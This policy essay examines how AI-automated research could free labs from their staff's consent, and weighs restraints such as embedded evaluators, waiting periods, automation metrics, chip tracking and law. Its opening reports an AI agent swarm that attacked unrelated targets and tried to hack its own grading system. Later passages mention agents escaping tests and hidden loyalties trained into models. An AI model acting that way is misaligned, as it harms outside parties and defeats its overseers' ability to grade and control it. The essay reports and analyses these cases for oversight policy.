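A developer that neglects safety may end up with AI that doesn't obey its owner either. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the system grading its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

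Errors could also accumulate when AI systems build their successors. Anthropic warns that misalignment, where a model's aims differ from its developer's, is rare in today's models but could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation. Suppose each new model has a 95% chance of following its owner's intentions, provided the previous one did. The chance that ten generations in a row do so is then about 60%. A hidden loyalty could change in the same way, so that after several generations the model served something other than its owner.

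Even a selfish developer therefore has reason to pay for some safety research. That research would protect the public somewhat, since nobody wants AI agents that attack computers at random. But making a model obey its developer does little to protect the public from the developer. Testing whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon does much more to protect the public than to help the developer control the model. A developer could drop those tests and keep paying for research on obedience.

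The danger of losing control might not deter the developer either. Its managers could underestimate the risk, or accept it because they would receive most of the profits and other people would suffer most of the damage. The risk is therefore a better reason to doubt that the developer would get what it wanted than to doubt that it would try.

### Would other dangers matter more by then?

By the time AI can replace the best researchers, it may be able to do so much else that their power to resign hardly matters. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into a single year that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.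 People might by then be more worried about AI-designed weapons, or about whether anyone could control AI at all.

If Patel is right, only months may pass between the point when a lab can do without its researchers and the point when AI can do almost anything. But the interval could be long if AI progress stays below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. A lab might then have excellent automated researchers that built models still mediocre at diplomacy or military planning. For several years, the lab could do without most of its research staff while much of the world carried on as usual.

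Even a short interval could be important, because the models a lab built during those months would presumably help to train more powerful ones. If its managers skipped a test or added a hidden loyalty, later models might inherit the loyalty or any flaw the test would have caught. Researchers are also among the people most likely to notice that a model is becoming hard to control, so losing them could make other dangers worse.

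Many researchers may also lose their leverage long before AI matches the best of them, as in the lab where only twenty people choose the experiments.

### AI could also do the safety work

A careful developer could use the same technology to do more safety research than it could by hiring people. Suppose a lab has 50 human safety researchers and enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers. If it assigns a tenth of the AI researchers to safety, it gains the equivalent of 1,000 people, twenty times its human team. Anthropic's April 2026 safety project suggests that AI can already do some of this work when people choose the problem and there is a clear way to score the answers.

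AI could also check what a lab is doing. Anthropic studied past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that having Claude automatically review every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before release. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed the bugs. Misconduct is harder to recognise than a bug, because someone may be trying to hide it. But an AI auditor could read every change to the training data and compare what a company reports to regulators with its internal records, which is more than any human team could read.

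This safety work takes resources from other research, though the slowdown may be tolerable. If a lab that relies almost entirely on AI researchers moves a fifth of them to safety, the formula in the two-lab example implies that the rest of its research slows by about 9% if they get none of the lab's chips for experiments, and by 20% if they get a fifth of those chips. A careless competitor would avoid this slowdown, so automation does not remove the temptation to neglect safety. But a lab could no longer justify that neglect by citing a shortage of qualified people.

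The benefit depends heavily on who directs the AI researchers. A company's managers decide how many of them work on safety, what they investigate and who sees the results. Looking for flaws also takes time that the company's best model could spend serving customers or improving its successor, and a listed company may have to justify that to investors.

Human safety researchers can act on what they find against their managers' wishes, by arguing with colleagues, resigning or going to a regulator. An AI auditor that reports only to the chief executive provides no protection against the chief executive. If the auditor could contact outsiders on its own, it might expose more misconduct, but it might also make false accusations or reveal secrets that the company had good reason to protect. Its owner could also retrain it. If the auditor were a copy of the model it was auditing, it might have the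 same blind spots, or even the same hidden loyalty.

The people running the checks would therefore have to be independent of the managers they were checking. A few human auditors could be far more effective with an AI system if they worked for a regulator, or for a board willing to overrule the chief executive. But if managers could choose the system's questions and discard its answers, they could use it to produce a reassuring report for outsiders.

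Automation could also give cautious leaders more freedom. Staff do not always push a company towards safety, and those with valuable shares may want it to move faster. A chief executive who delays a model today risks losing impatient researchers to a competitor. With automated research, she could wait without that worry, though investors might still object. Replacing researchers would remove their influence in both directions, so a company's behaviour would depend more on a few leaders and on anyone who could overrule them.

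### Has any developer done this?

As of December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have used AI to get round a refusal by its staff, including in the disputes over military work at Google and OpenAI.

Some parts of the argument have been observed. Employers have sometimes gone ahead despite their researchers' objections, AI does a growing share of the labs' work, and researchers have deliberately trained hidden loyalties into small models. Other parts are still inferences, including the predictions that AI will be able to do nearly all of the research, that labs will then employ few researchers, and that some developer will use its new freedom to do what its staff would have refused.

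A clear case of a developer using AI in place of researchers who objected would be surprising this early, because a lab whose best people refused a difficult project in 2026 probably still could not have done it without them. But if an engineer refused on principle to write a piece of code, an AI agent could probably have written it, and this may have happened somewhere without becoming public.

Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether a developer had done this. The clearest proof would be internal records showing that AI agents completed a task after employees refused it, but a manager can reassign work without writing down why. Companies also decide how much outsiders may publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. METR could interview a range of Anthropic's employees, but at a lab with only ten researchers, all chosen for their loyalty, an evaluator would have fewer people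 to ask and less reason to believe the answers.

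## What could restrain a developer that no longer needs its researchers' consent?

Researchers can restrain a developer because they can resign, even without a law or inspector. If AI removes that restraint, a substitute has to work at a company where few people know what is happening and managers don't want scrutiny. Most of the safeguards labs had adopted by December 2026 depend on the developer's cooperation, so they would be least effective at the most worrying companies.

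### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

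Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has signed the White House accord, in which companies pledged to partner with outside auditors or evaluators.

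The terms for outside reviews of Anthropic have improved because Anthropic agreed to improve them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though the company made no redactions. For the later assessment of research acceleration, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is why so much of METR's evidence is missing from it. A less willing developer could offer worse terms or refuse outside review altogether.

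Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, accepts free use of the labs' models, and has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It also has no legal authority, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges ranks this objection last, but it matters most when a developer is unwilling to be restrained, because the developer can dismiss METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, but that judgement had no legal force. An older note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR had not meant to claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

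Voluntary access still has some value, because throwing evaluators out would alarm customers, staff and governments, but there would be no such alarm if the developer had never let them in.

Six evaluators among 5,300 employees is about one for every 880. A lab with ten researchers would be easier to watch in some ways. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and that a company can monitor them continuously in a way that people would not accept. An evaluator who could search those logs might learn more than she would in a lab full of people, who settle many things in informal conversation. But she would need AI to help her read the logs, and would have to trust that the developer had handed over all of them.

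Evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator can fairly easily establish whether a company ran a test it had promised, but it is much harder to tell whether a good result means the model is safe. Embedded evaluators would therefore be better at catching managers who skip tests than at certifying that a new model is trustworthy.

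If a developer can refuse access to evaluators, the obvious remedy is to make access compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, including for risks from automated research. His November essay goes further. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes its proposal that all frontier companies be required to admit evaluators, and that the government be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. The power over internal use matters most here, because a developer with automated researchers could do a great deal before it released anything.

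Governments can already act without a company's consent, as the June export control on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department cited only undefined national security concerns for the control. That helps explain why Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, since officials could use the same power against a company that had refused them something.

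### Waiting before a new model does research

Amodei's second idea is a speed limit. After a developer trains a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the next one. He suggests that legislation set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and allow an agency to lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and may still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days.

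Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. The company put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is moving over 100 more technical staff, including several of its most senior capability leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

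The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long the measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company would continue its research during the delay and could use its discoveries in the later run.

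Waiting periods do more, if companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid automation. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The last column shows their figures, and the other two show Lifland's.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
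| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The estimates come from the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. They still fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

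Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait extremely inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. He also objects that Amodei will accept the longer wait only if competitors do too.

A lab that waits alone loses research labour, which helps to explain that condition. At Anthropic's recent pace of improvement, and with the earlier estimates of what a better model is worth, a lab whose research model was 14 days out of date would get 1.2 to 1.4 times less research labour from each chip. At 60 days the factor would be about 2 to 4. Anthropic has volunteered for the version whose loss it can easily absorb.

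A wait could also help by giving people time to examine a model before it takes over part of their work, but they would have to be able to act on what they found. A developer with ten loyal researchers could wait the full 14 days without asking anyone to examine the model. It might also present one large improvement as several small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule catches every increment. To enforce the rule, an inspector would need records of which model had worked on which research job.

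### If only one developer slows down

If a careful developer holds back, a less careful one may take the lead. Anthropic has used this argument to justify its own existence. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier.

The bet leaves a lab little room to slow down alone. With American competitors only a few months behind, a lab that waited 60 to 90 days after each model could lose most of its lead. That might give the advantage to the kind of company its caution was meant to guard against.

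Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do, and he supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing towards superintelligence to set a good example also encourages others to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the example justifies the added racing. He also doubts the recruitment evidence a little, since a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its responsible practices whether or not they drew her there.

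If Mowshowitz is right, the leader's restraint would help a careless competitor less than the simple version of the dilemma suggests. Followers copy the leader's discoveries, rent its models and raise money by promising to catch up with it, and they would lose some of these benefits if the leader stopped. But they would keep their own researchers and chips, so a competitor only three months behind could probably continue without much help.

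It is unclear whether competitors would join in. When Anthropic called for a pause in June, Scientific American quoted a doubter who thought Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China. According to Parekh, Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among several technology leaders who endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours in September. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and Washington called the plan a hoax. The endorsements are weak evidence of what any of these leaders would do, because endorsing an essay did not commit them to anything.

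Lifland thinks that even a coordinated American slowdown would be too short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

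### Reporting how much research AI does

A government cannot respond to a developer's independence from its staff unless it can detect that independence in advance. The July "Pacing the Frontier" statement asked for the means to slow automated research, which would require a way to measure it. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, six of which are especially relevant to whether people can still influence what a developer does.

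| Metric | Possible sign that people matter less | Why it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of researchers, by team | It falls | Automation may raise demand for people first |
| Compute for internal AI work, relative to serving customers | It rises | Efficient models need less compute for the same work |
| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises | Larger training runs also raise it |
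| Actions AI may take without human approval | The list grows | Managers may ignore the written rules |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | It grows | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |
| Share of researchers' time spent reviewing AI's work | It falls | People may be reviewing faster with better tools |

The third metric is the easiest to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put it at about 59% for Anthropic, 72% for Z.ai and 75% for MiniMax, counting only staff and compute costs. Anthropic pays its people far more than MiniMax does, and its staff figure includes other costs, so the difference doesn't mean that MiniMax had automated more of its research. Changes within one company would be more informative, especially alongside a breakdown of how the chips were used.

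None of the 14 metrics directly measures how much a walkout would hurt a developer. A regulator could add a simpler measure, the number of people who have to agree before a large training run or a release goes ahead. If that number fell from forty to three, the regulator would have reason to look more closely, even if the company was still hiring.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide which company had changed most, so a regulator worried about a particular developer would need that developer's own numbers.

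The developer itself would usually measure how much of its research is automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations verify the figures. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, urges outside groups to measure research automation and compute allocation as technical groundwork for a pause.

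Timing may be a worse problem than honesty. Suppose AI already does nearly everything at a lab, and progress depends on a few people who set the research direction. If AI then learned to set the direction too, the lab could suddenly do without those people, yet most of the metrics would barely move. The metrics would be better at showing that a lab was approaching this point than that it had passed it.

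### Watching the chips

A developer that no longer needs its researchers' consent still depends on others to sell it chips and supply electricity. Chips become a better point of control as the AI running on them replaces human researchers. In the two-lab example, halving a lab's compute reduces its research output by about 34% when people do all the work, but by about half when AI does almost all of it, because the lab can then run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

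Large purchases of chips and cloud computing are hard to conceal, and the sellers keep their own records. Governments could require chip makers and cloud companies to report their biggest customers. The clearest advantage of this over whistleblowing and voluntary evaluators is that it doesn't depend on anyone inside the developer speaking up.

But a purchase does not show what the chips will be used for. If five chips can do one researcher's work, a developer needs only 5,000 to replace 1,000 people. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips could move that many from customer service over a weekend without buying any. Tracking purchases could therefore show which companies are able to automate their research, but finding out whether they have done so requires records of how they use their chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that labels each job on a computing cluster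 by type. An uncooperative developer could mislabel the jobs, so someone independent would have to check a sample.

Lifland prefers to limit the compute that companies may use for AI research. Amodei's alternative is to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Under a compute limit, inspectors would measure compute use and would not have to decide whether a model was safe. They would still have to distinguish research from other work, which could be difficult because an AI agent fixing a bug in a product may look much like one fixing a bug in a training program.

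Amodei supports three chip bills, which Mowshowitz lists as the MATCH provisions in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch bill and the Chip Security bill. Amodei presents them as ways to restrain China, and they would do little to reveal how an American developer uses chips at home.

### The law in December 2026

The most relevant American law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, by default every three months. The law therefore covers automated research before a company releases anything, but it mostly requires disclosure and does not set a safety standard. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than the average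 annual cost of an Anthropic employee.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not protect them for telling a journalist. It may not cover a capabilities researcher at all. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a suspected breach of the law, but much of what researchers object to is legal.

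Whistleblower laws can't help if AI has replaced the people who would have spoken up. In the earlier example of a secret project, 300 people each had a 1% chance of telling an outsider. With only ten people, each would need a 26% chance for a leak to be as likely. Legal protection might make each person somewhat more likely to speak, but probably not 26 times as likely.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The AI Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

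Whether these powers cover research inside a lab is disputed. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests from which AI agents escaped. But the exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks another company's computers is plainly acting outside the lab. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

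If the lawyers are right, the exemption would be most useful to a developer that kept its best model for its own research. The Commission's main penalties, exclusion from the market and fines based on turnover, would also have little effect on a company that sells nothing. Such a company would need patient investors to pay for its chips.

The most restrictive US bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) explains that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.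 Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) notes that any strong bill would need President Trump's signature.

A narrower ban would have to define what it prohibits. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to filter training data and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. If a law banned only the far end, a developer could keep three people to approve whatever the AI proposed and claim to comply. A ban meant to preserve human judgement would need to specify how many people must take part and what they must be able to refuse.

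### Would such rules be premature, or protect today's leaders?

Some people think a slowdown would do more harm than the dangers it is meant to prevent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment, which would be difficult to restart if it stopped. A pause would therefore probably turn into a long AI winter, and humanity might never get the benefits of superintelligence. This argument applies much less to reporting rules or inspectors, which would cost investors little.

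Because the science is immature, as Cotra points out, a law passed now might lock in poor tests and reward companies for passing them. Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public so that outsiders can develop better standards, which suggests starting with disclosure. But if a government waits for settled methods, the researchers who could have warned it may already have lost their influence.

Others suspect the motives of the companies asking for rules. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and that sceptics see such warnings as a strategy to draw regulators to the frontier of AI while the company keeps racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train". A leading company does benefit if the law slows those trying to catch up. But Amodei's speed limit would also bind Anthropic,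 and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits, which one would not expect if the company only wanted protection.

The cost of complying is a better reason to worry about entrenchment. If each developer had to pay for six evaluators at the average cost of an Anthropic employee, the bill would be about $7.7 million a year. That is roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's spending on staff, but 6% for a start-up with 100 researchers on the same pay. Either public funding for evaluators or an exemption for small developers would remove most of this difference.

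Lawmakers who exempt small developers would need to define "small" carefully. SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded lab with no product could fall below the revenue limit. An exemption based on the number of employees would be worse, because a developer that had replaced its researchers with AI might have only a few dozen staff. The size of its computing budget would be a much better guide to whether it needed oversight.
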